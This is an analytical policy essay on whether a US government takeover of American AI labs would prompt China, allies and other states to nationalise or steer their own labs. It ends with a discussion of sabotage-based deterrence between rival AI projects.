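State investment in DeepSeek's second funding round bought too little control to look like the start of a takeover. The round's investors put their money into a partnership that holds 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek and gives them no votes (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). If state investors supplied 27 per cent of that money, they hold less than 5 per cent of the company through the partnership, which is managed by a firm that Liang almost wholly owns.

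*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that some state investors stayed out because their own rules barred them from investing through such a structure. 动察Beating describes a state-backed fund that offered 3 billion yuan in the first round and got only a company email address.

Outsiders can easily overestimate the state's role in such deals. In May, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that a government chip fund was leading DeepSeek's first funding round, but Liang was the largest investor when the deal closed. Lazarus has stronger evidence about the industry as a whole. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025.

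### Passports, foreign money and exports

Beijing has been much stricter about who and what may leave the country. DeepSeek employees began handing in their passports in March 2025, soon after the company's R1 model startled the American AI industry. (The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the handover to 2026, but R1 came out in January 2025.) The official reason was that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets.

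By May 2026 Chinese authorities required leading AI staff at other private companies, including Alibaba, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web describes the passport requirement as an informal exit ban without court review. China's restrictions don't stop researchers from resigning, but make it hard for them to join a foreign lab.

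In late April 2026 China's economic planning agency and other departments told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American investment unless they had clearance. Lazarus says Meta's $2 billion deal for Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, prompted the order. Beijing also blocked the deal, and several labs are considering moving their legal home back to the mainland.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The bans would cover large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and AI agents that serve national defence, vital infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

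A lab would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This requirement affects Chinese labs more than it would affect OpenAI, because many Chinese labs publish their weights. On 22 October an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). If registration remains a condition of open release, officials could stop a lab from publishing its best model by refusing to register it.

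### Who was responding to whom

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | | Restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
| August 2023 | Registration rules for generative AI take effect | |
| October 2023 | | Biden orders developers to report safety tests |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Ban on US investment in Chinese AI takes effect |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff start handing in passports | |
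| February–March 2026 | | Pentagon threatens Anthropic and labels it a supply-chain risk |
| April–May 2026 | Limits on US investment; wider travel curbs | |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek completes its first outside funding round | Early-access order; talk of buying shares; Fable 5 suspension |
| October 2026 | Draft export controls; second DeepSeek round | |

Several of China's controls on AI came before the American actions that might seem to have prompted them. China had registration before the United States had even a reporting rule, and Chinese authorities took DeepSeek employees' passports more than a year before American officials pulled a model from the market. DeepSeek's investors had signed their agreements by the end of May, so the national fund's vote cannot have been a response to anything Trump did in June.

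China's limits on American investment are a more plausible case of imitation, since Washington had already banned such investment from its side. But they came fifteen months after the American ban and straight after the Manus affair. The ban may have made them easier to justify without being the reason for them.

The wider travel curbs look more like the next step in an existing policy than a response to the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic three months earlier. Chinese officials could have concluded from that dispute that AI researchers had become a military asset, but they had already reached much the same conclusion about DeepSeek's staff in 2025.

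China proposed revising its export control list four months after Washington used its own export rules against Fable 5. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministry would probably say this even if it were responding to Washington. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, it added recommendation algorithms to the same list, which gave Beijing a veto over the deal.

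The content of the draft suggests a different motive this time. The American order stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights Anthropic had no plan to release. The Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models but restrict where the weights can go. It addresses a problem that comes from the popularity of Chinese models abroad, and China would have had that problem whatever happened to Fable 5. The American example may have affected the timing, but there is no good evidence that it did.

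The larger share of state money in DeepSeek's second round is equally ambiguous evidence that China is following the United States. It came after the American talk of buying shares, but DeepSeek was also raising twice as much as in June, and large state companies were an obvious source of money. If the Chinese government had been copying Trump's plan to gain influence through shareholdings, it would presumably have asked for voting rights.

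American chip controls probably affected China more than anything the US government did to its own labs. They gave the Chinese government a strong reason to want Chinese chips and state-backed data centres years before anyone in the White House proposed buying a stake in OpenAI.

### How the army gets its AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) gets AI from state-owned arms companies, its own research institutes and civilian suppliers that bid for contracts. Buying from civilian suppliers is part of military-civil fusion, a national policy of making civilian technology, staff and factories available to the armed forces. Xi Jinping has chaired a central commission on the policy since 2017.

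Private firms often win AI-related contracts from China's military. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 award notices for such contracts from 2023 and 2024. About three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were firms with no declared state ownership. Most of these firms were much smaller and more specialised than a frontier lab.

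The Cairo Review has a point when it argues that there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. An earlier essay in the same journal, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, went further and said that the companies building China's most advanced models had "little or no links" to the military.

The stronger claim is hard to defend now. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models. A senior American official had told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but Reuters could not verify this. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, as WireScreen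 notes, though a company can be listed for contributing to military-civil fusion even if it sells no weapons.

These findings don't prove that DeepSeek's engineers work with the army, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a PLA unit or an arms company can download and adapt a model without asking. The Pentagon, by contrast, had to negotiate with Anthropic. As long as China's best models are open, a state takeover of the companies that make them would add little to the PLA's access.

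If Chinese labs stopped publishing their strongest models, the PLA could no longer just download them and would need a contract, an order or a friendly shareholder to get them. Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed since 2025, and a lab with a model as good as Mythos at breaking into networks would have commercial and security reasons to do the same. A secret American project could make labs close their models sooner, because Beijing would be less willing to let the US download Chinese models while American ones stayed secret.

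### Why Beijing might steer before it seized

China could legally take over a lab and could afford to. Its constitution lets the state expropriate private property in the public interest if it pays compensation, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation allows requisitions in an emergency. DeepSeek's second funding round valued it at 615.5 billion yuan, about a third of China's official defence budget for 2025. Buying OpenAI would take a far larger share of the Pentagon's budget.

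The Cairo Review argues that Beijing would hold back for two other reasons. It has so many ways of directing private companies that it seldom needs to own them. And its leaders know that frontier AI depends on talented staff, competition and freedom to experiment, which officials could easily damage. As evidence of this worry, the essay cites Chinese policy texts that promise better pay for researchers, easier movement between companies and institutes, and support for private business. The government also passed a law in 2025 to promote the private economy.

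Promises like these are weak evidence on their own, since Chinese officials also praised private enterprise before their crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and 2021. But the crackdown itself fits the argument. The authorities stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares, forced it to reorganise and fined it. Its founder, Jack Ma, eventually gave up control, but Ant remained a private company throughout.

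The essay lists five conditions that could lead Beijing to take harder measures:

- A lab becomes indispensable and resists official guidance, especially on military or security work.
- A model causes a serious cyber, biological or political incident.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
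- The state loses control of compute because labs rely on foreign data centres, cloud services or investors.

An American takeover is not on the list. The closest condition is the fourth, which concerns what American AI can do rather than who owns it. A takeover would matter under this condition mainly as a clue to what American officials had seen or intended.

According to the essay, even if one of the conditions arose, Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, more party involvement, compulsory government access, control over who gets chips, and partnerships with state companies or national laboratories. It would take ownership only if these failed. Beijing has already faced a mild version of the fifth condition, when an American company tried to buy Manus, a promising start-up. Beijing blocked the sale and restricted foreign investment but did not nationalise any company.

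### Are the labs state assets already?

Many American analysts would find this distinction naive. They think China has effectively nationalised its labs already, because no founder could refuse a serious request from the party. The travel curbs support this view, since a company whose employees need official permission to go on holiday abroad is not private in the sense that Anthropic is.

But the same government did not get voting rights for the state companies that put billions into DeepSeek, either because it could not or because it did not try. It also failed to change which chips the company trained on. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and its schedule slipped.

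Beijing can therefore stop a lab from acting much more reliably than it can make the lab succeed. The "state asset" view is right about sales, travel and foreign investors, but much less convincing about research. If it were right about research too, an American takeover could hardly lead Beijing to take more control of its labs, because it would already control them.

### Is Beijing racing for AGI?

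Another view is that Beijing has no reason to copy an American AGI project because it isn't pursuing AGI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the researcher Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that China was concentrating on using existing AI while Silicon Valley was preoccupied with superhuman machines. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of the same month supports their argument. It sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but no target date for anything like superintelligence.

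The companies do not all share these priorities. Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek was pursuing AGI (Jiang 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Official language is also hard to interpret, because the Chinese term for AGI can equally mean "general-purpose AI". The city of Beijing's 2023 measures to promote it could have referred to either.

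If this view is correct, Chinese leaders would probably respond to an American takeover as they would to any other military programme, with more money and tighter security. But they could change their minds about AGI, especially if the American government had just spent over a trillion dollars on its labs.

A takeover might still surprise Beijing less than Americans expect. Chinese analysts had already concluded from the Anthropic dispute that Washington would override a lab's ethical objections, and The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing works on the assumption that the American government and its labs are closely intertwined. It says that a former NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board and lab leaders' comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons strengthen this impression.

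This summary is second-hand, and analysts do not decide policy. But if Chinese leaders think the same way, they would learn less from a formal US takeover than the American public would.

### The scenario in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of Chinese nationalisation is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a fictional account of a race to superintelligence. In the story, China's leader decides in mid-2026 that the country is falling behind and nationalises its AI research. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by "DeepCent", an invented company, and many move to a secure zone beside a nuclear power station. The collective soon has almost half of China's AI compute and gets more than 80 per cent of new chips. Later, China steals the weights of the leading American model.

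What happened by mid-2026 was almost the opposite of the scenario. The labs remained separate. DeepSeek took its first outside money on terms that protected its founder, and Moonshot and StepFun were preparing to go public, as MiniMax and Zhipu already had. Tencent and Alibaba were investing in start-ups that compete with their own models. The scenario was more accurate about security, since the travel curbs serve much the same purpose as its guarded research zone.

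It may also have been right about what would push China to centralise. DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei can supply only about 16,000 at first, according to 动察Beating. When chips are that scarce, a government could create a leading lab just by deciding who gets them. China has not done so openly, and American models may not yet be far enough ahead to make it try. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web.

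Even in the story, China centralises first, while the leading American lab is still private. It does so because it is short of chips and behind in the race, not in response to an American takeover. The Cairo Review essay also endorses a criticism that such scenarios portray leaders as "extremely cavalier" about the strategic balance. The essay gives more weight to the risk that either government wrongly believes the other is ahead, which could happen without a takeover on either side.

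### How far a US takeover would move China

China already lets its AI labs operate only on conditions set by the state, and has partly integrated them with defence and intelligence work. An American takeover would most plausibly lead it to extend that integration. Beijing would choose two or three labs, give them priority for Huawei's chips, require them to hand over their best models before release and move their most sensitive work to secure sites. It would probably stop them from publishing the weights of those models. Liang and Yang would keep their shares, and their companies would go on selling chatbots.

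China could take most of these steps without any American takeover, because the chip shortage and the growing power of the models already give it reasons to. It would be following the US only to the extent that it acted sooner or went further because of Washington. That effect would be largest if the Pentagon ran the American project in secret, since the PLA would then have a strong argument for guaranteed access to Chinese models. If a civilian fund bought shares in OpenAI and paid dividends to households, Beijing would have little reason to do anything new.

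State ownership of the leading Chinese labs is much less likely. It would become plausible if a founder refused to cooperate in a crisis, or if the private labs fell so far behind a successful American project that Beijing had little to lose by merging them. An early sign would be a change in who holds the voting rights at DeepSeek. Until October 2026, the state had been willing to invest billions in DeepSeek without asking for voting rights.

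## Whether allies and other states would follow

China could respond to a US takeover by nationalising its own AI labs, but almost no other country has a lab worth nationalising.

### How little there is to nationalise

Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work linked AI chips can do. China had 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 per cent. The United States produced forty notable AI models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three.

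The compute figures are rough. They match an Epoch AI data set that covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. The data set sorts clusters by location, so an American company's data centre in Sweden counts as Swedish. Ownership is also concentrated. In April 2026 Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said five companies controlled 70 per cent of global AI compute, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier.

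A few governments could seize an AI developer, or part of one. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Parliament could in principle pass a law to take its British offices. But Google would still have the chips and probably the weights, and the researchers could move to California. France has Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models. Investors valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025, less than 2 per cent of the value they put on OpenAI six months later. France could afford to buy Mistral, but the company is well behind the American leaders, and France would have to keep buying chips to catch up. The cost of adoption, which Horowitz's theory stresses, would put off most governments before they asked whether they could run a lab well.

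Segal writes that these middle powers hope to lead in one part of the industry, such as chips or energy, and to gain as much from using AI widely as others do from inventing it. But he warns that they may never catch up if AI starts to improve itself and still needs enormous amounts of compute.

### What governments were already doing

The Gulf monarchies come closest to owning their AI industries. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, with the crown prince as chairman. In Abu Dhabi, a government research institute has published its own Falcon models since 2023, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, the country's main AI company. If Washington took over its labs, these governments would have little to nationalise in response. But ownership can be of little use without chips, and their data centres depend on American processors, which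 need US export licences. G42 also had to promise to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

France has put some of its military AI under AMIAD, a defence ministry agency created in May 2024. The agency builds AI for the armed forces and has its own supercomputer for classified work, but it doesn't train frontier models. In January 2026, weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, the ministry announced an agreement that gives the French forces access to Mistral's models, with AMIAD in charge of carrying it out. This is military control in a narrow sense, because the ministry decides what its own agency builds but has no say over what Mistral sells to others.

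Other governments subsidise private developers. In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to compete to build a national model, with the state supplying chips and data and dropping weaker teams along the way. India's programme, which dates from March 2024, rents chips to Indian companies at a subsidised price. In 2025 it picked a start-up, Sarvam, to build a large model for Indian languages. In both countries the companies remain private, and the government's influence comes mostly from deciding who gets the compute.

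In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By November 2026 it was planning seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is less than a fifth of what Amazon alone plans to spend this year. According to The Decoder, Europe also lacks the power generation for large data centres.

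Russia is the one rival in this group, and its state was deeply involved in AI long before 2026. The government owns just over half of Sberbank, a bank that helped write the 2019 national AI strategy and launched a chatbot, GigaChat, in 2023. Yandex, the other main developer, is private, but a foundation close to the state can block a sale of important assets. The Russian government would have strong reasons to fear an American military project. It could merge the two companies' AI work by decree, but sanctions would still keep it short of chips. Yandex started one of its 2025 models from the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen, which suggests how much Russian developers already rely on Chinese work.

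Many governments buy American AI. On 2 June 2026 Canada's AI minister said the federal government now had access to Mythos through an Anthropic programme that lets selected organisations scan their own systems for security flaws, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). A few governments have turned to Chinese models instead. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme that adapts models to south-east Asian languages, had built on models from the American company Meta, but in November 2025 it released a version based on the Chinese model Qwen.

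| Response | Example | Began |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked companies | Russia's GigaChat | 2023 |
| | Saudi Arabia's Humain | May 2025 |
| Defence ministry agency | France's AMIAD | May 2024 |
| Subsidised companies and public compute | India's AI programme | March 2024 |
| | EU gigafactories | February 2025 |
| | South Korea's model competition | August 2025 |
| Chinese open-weight models | AI Singapore's use of Qwen | November 2025 |
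| Reliance on US suppliers | Canada's access to Mythos | June 2026 |

Every policy in the table except Canada's began before 2026, so the American moves of that year cannot have caused them. Canada decided to depend on an American lab, which is almost the opposite of following the American example.

A later expansion could still count as following the US, and the two or three extra gigafactories are the best candidate. But the Commission had received 76 proposals for sites by June 2025, far more than it had planned for, so it had reason to expand regardless of what Washington did.

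Some of these policies may have been responses to earlier American behaviour. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) distinguished "strong" sovereignty, in which a country supplies everything its AI needs, from a "weak" kind, in which trusted allies control part of the supply. Most governments had accepted the weak kind. Frazier thought they were losing confidence in it by April 2025, partly because of a rule President Biden's administration issued in his last days in office. The rule let eighteen countries buy American AI chips more or less freely, capped sales to most others, and allowed almost none to about 25 adversaries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, but governments had learned that the United States was willing to ration chips. If they were reacting to the United States, it was because they might have to go without chips, not because of who owned OpenAI.

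### What allies said when the models went off

Allied governments briefly experienced what a closed American project might be like when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in June 2026. Britain spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

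In public, British ministers were calmer. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of a House of Lords debate on 16 June, quotes the minister as saying that Britain was "not a bystander", because its AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. One peer replied that the institute had found ways round the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. Early access gave Britain information, but no power over the release and no influence over the suspension.

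European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", though he welcomed the fact that American officials took the dangers seriously. He asked Washington to share its best models and promised more money for French AI in case it did not, according to Newsday (2026).

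Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, avoided blaming anyone for the Anthropic shutdown. He said Canada would be making a mistake if it did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reported that Carney, who ran the Bank of Canada during that crisis, compared the shutdown to the way the crisis spread between banks.

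At the G7 summit that week, allied delegates talked to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about letting "trusted partners" use the restricted models. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said the partners might be countries or companies. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that safe access to the best models was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). She also praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. Two weeks later the US lifted the controls for everyone, so no exemption was needed for the time being.

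In these statements, allied leaders mostly asked for access and promised to depend less on it in future, and none proposed taking over a company. Macron's promise of extra money is the clearest case of an allied government doing more because of what Washington did, but a subsidy gives the state only a little more control over a company.

Britain's plans hardly changed. According to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), Kendall had already called on 29 April for a "decisive move" towards backing British technology companies and promised a plan for AI hardware. In a London Tech Week speech published online three days before the suspension, Kendall said Britain needed "greater sovereign control" over AI. In the Lords debate, the minister put the total at £1.6 billion: £1.1 billion for the hardware plan and £500 million for investment in British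 AI companies.

Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, asked in the same debate for a British national model, which he said would cost millions of pounds, not billions of dollars. The minister promised only to look into it. A model that cheap could be useful to hospitals or broadcasters, but it would not replace Fable 5. The government would prefer to control a few technologies that other countries cannot do without, to give it something to bargain with. The Netherlands already has this kind of influence through ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. For a medium-sized country, investing in such technologies looks like a better use of money than funding a frontier lab, although British chip start-ups are far from having ASML's influence.

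Money that governments spend on digital sovereignty can also go to American companies. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, a newsletter by informationmatters, reports that the British government was looking for a broker to combine existing clouds, most of them American, into a national compute resource. If Washington took over the cloud companies along with the labs, it would control part of that resource.

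The harshest reactions came from politicians outside government. The French left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", and the conservative Bruno Retailleau warned that others could cut off a dependent country overnight, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Both were prominent figures ahead of France's 2027 presidential election. A permanent American takeover would strengthen their argument far more than eighteen days without Fable 5, and a French president who had campaigned on it might want a veto over Mistral's decisions or a large public stake. France has a stronger combination of motive, money and a domestic AI company it could take over than any other ally.

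Other governments would probably compete for access to frontier models first. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued in July that Canada should demand a legal guarantee that its companies would face the same security tests as American ones. Failing that, he wanted Canada to get frontier models before other allies. If every ally bargained like this, the US could play them off against each other, and they would find it harder to build an alternative together.

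### Would US control send users to Chinese models?

The Cairo Review argues that each increase in Washington's power over American labs makes open-weight models more attractive, especially Chinese ones, because American officials cannot switch them off. This reasoning is sound but limited. In a letter opposing the June order, more than 80 cybersecurity leaders pointed out that a Chinese model, Kimi 2.7, was still freely available.

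Chinese models were spreading well before then. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Its December 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 1 per cent of the service's weekly traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13 per cent over the year. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found that Chinese models had 17 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones.

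Neither study covers June 2026, so they cannot show whether the suspension changed anyone's choice. They do show that the rise of Chinese models can be explained without it, since those models were already cheap, good and free to adapt. Both studies are also biased, because OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to switch models, and one person may download a model many times without using it.

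Better evidence for the Cairo Review's claim comes from countries that American companies don't serve. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia, but found it was small in North America and Europe. Where people cannot easily get American models, many use Chinese ones. But these countries are also on good terms with Beijing, and being cut off for years is very different from an eighteen-day suspension.

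The suspension offers a way to test whether fear of Washington pushes foreign users towards Chinese models. Users everywhere, including Americans, lost access to Fable 5, but only foreigners had reason to think that Washington would single them out again. If that fear matters, Chinese models should have gained more users abroad than in the United States after 12 June, and kept them once Fable 5 came back. Without that comparison, the claim is a reasonable guess.

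A government that wants independence may not get it from Chinese models either, because China's draft export rules could stop Chinese labs from publishing their next models. Tarassenko told the Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models, "for obvious reasons". Allies that share intelligence with the United States would find it especially hard to use a Chinese model in a sensitive system.

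### A project shared with allies

If the US government built a single AI project, it could invite its allies to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes such a project as a US-led public-private partnership. Its members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries, such as France and the Netherlands, along with chip companies, cloud providers and labs. Belfield would exclude China because he considers the risk of espionage too high.

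The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would contribute essential parts of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada would provide skilled researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia would provide plenty of power for data centres. Governments and private investors would share the project's cost, which could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The partners would agree to buy the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster and train one frontier model as a trial. If that went well, they would build larger clusters and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects.

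In return, the allies would be able to use the models. They might use them online, or the project might send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could adapt the model for local use. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under supervision. The clusters would be in the United States, and American agencies would be in charge of security.

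Belfield also argues that the partnership would frighten rivals less than a purely American project. A president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with the AI if several governments and companies had to know about it. The partners would have to tell each other when a training run was starting and how much compute it would use, and they could share some of this information with China to reassure it. If that worked, the partnership would weaken two reasons for other states to follow the US, since allies would have access to the models and China would have less to fear.

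Belfield ranks the partnership above both a private project and a purely national one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two other qualities. It ranks second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. The United States would object mainly that joint decisions are slow and that other members could outvote it. Belfield therefore expects it to make the decisions itself after consulting the other members, who could complain or leave but would have no vote. The United States would also worry about spies entering through its partners, as Klaus Fuchs did when he came to Los Alamos with the British team.

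For allies, the biggest weakness seems to be their lack of a vote. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners pay different amounts and get different levels of access. Turkey was a partner and had put more than $1 billion into the programme when the US expelled it in 2019 for buying Russian air defences. A partner in an AI project could lose access just as suddenly, and would have fewer researchers and chips at home after giving them to the project. British officials might also remember that Congress ended the atomic partnership in 1946.

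Belfield thinks the allies could bargain for better terms by threatening to build a project without the United States, and mentions a European proposal to spend €100 billion over five to seven years. The four largest American cloud companies now plan to spend more than that every two months. On Segal's figures, the allies would have less than a seventh of the American total even if they pooled all the compute outside the United States and China. Their real leverage is that the United States cannot make advanced chips without them. But Belfield admits that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would hesitate to use this leverage because they need American protection against China.

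American companies' spending has also weakened Washington's case for including allies. Belfield's first argument is that allies would share a cost too large for almost any company, but private investors have been willing to pay it so far. An American government that took over the labs might conclude that it needed allies' money less than their machines and engineers, which it can already get through trade.

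### The Manchester Compact

Britain has since tried to set rules for all AI, whoever owned it. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, offered Britain in September as an "honest broker" for a global agreement. He set out the plan in more detail on 30 November. Its central principle is human control over AI at all times (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

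The compact has no rule about ownership. The Pentagon could take over every American lab and still say that humans were in control, because officers would be giving the orders. The compact's provisions for disclosure and independent checks would be much harder to combine with a secret military project. They could also do more than its other parts to prevent other states from following out of fear, since a government that could learn about accidents and test results in a rival's project would have less need to assume the worst. Because disclosure would give rivals this information, a state that wanted a secret project would probably ask for a national security exemption.

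The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, so Britain could raise the question there with nearly all the governments that matter. But the group works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both Washington and Beijing. The White House chose voluntary commitments in its September accord with AI companies, and it may not want foreign inspectors to have more access than American ones.

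Burnham's position is also a little awkward, because Britain will be asking the United States and China to accept independent checks that it does not yet require of labs in London. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, although members of Parliament have been pressing for stronger oversight at home. Waiting avoids driving companies away with rules that other countries don't have.

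## What rivals might do instead of copying

A government that fears an American AI project but cannot match it could try to stop the project before it finishes, rather than copy it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals already have this option and would use it. It calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

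The argument is that Chinese leaders would have a reason to stop an American attempt to build superintelligence whether or not the Americans could control it. If the Americans kept control of the system, they could dominate China, and if they lost control, China would suffer along with everybody else. American leaders would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

A rival would first have to detect the project by spying on the labs and watching for very large data centres. It would then warn that it was ready to disrupt any project that came too close to superintelligence. If the warning failed, the rival could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres or power stations, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. A government that expected to lose its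 project before completing it would gain little by starting, so both sides would hold back. Each would also have a reason to let inspectors see that its commercial data centres were harmless.

This works only while the projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. They want governments to agree not to build such defences, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

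Sabotage has slowed a nuclear programme before. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so sabotaging an American or Chinese AI project would be much riskier.

### Would the threat work?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that nobody knows where the red line is. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a usable line is the point where a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have indicated that a devastating cyberattack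 could bring a nuclear response, without defining "devastating", and nobody has tested that threat.

The proposed line is still blurry because labs are automating research gradually, and an outsider would find it hard to tell when the remaining humans no longer mattered to the work. Another critic, David Abecassis, warns that the final stage could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it lasting months to years.

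Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's AI work to know when to attack. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better training method may leave no visible trace, which is why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could therefore miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a new national cloud service for a superintelligence project and attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, whether or not governments adopt their proposals. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway, but a mistake does far more harm if the policy is to attack.

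Sabotage might also fail. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a government could spread training over many sites, move it after an attack or rebuild what it lost. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive, because frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off too much heat to hide underground easily. In a reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who appears to be one of the original authors accepts that this could change if training needed less centralised computing, and suggests that states might then agree to keep their chips in a few places so that they remained vulnerable to each other.

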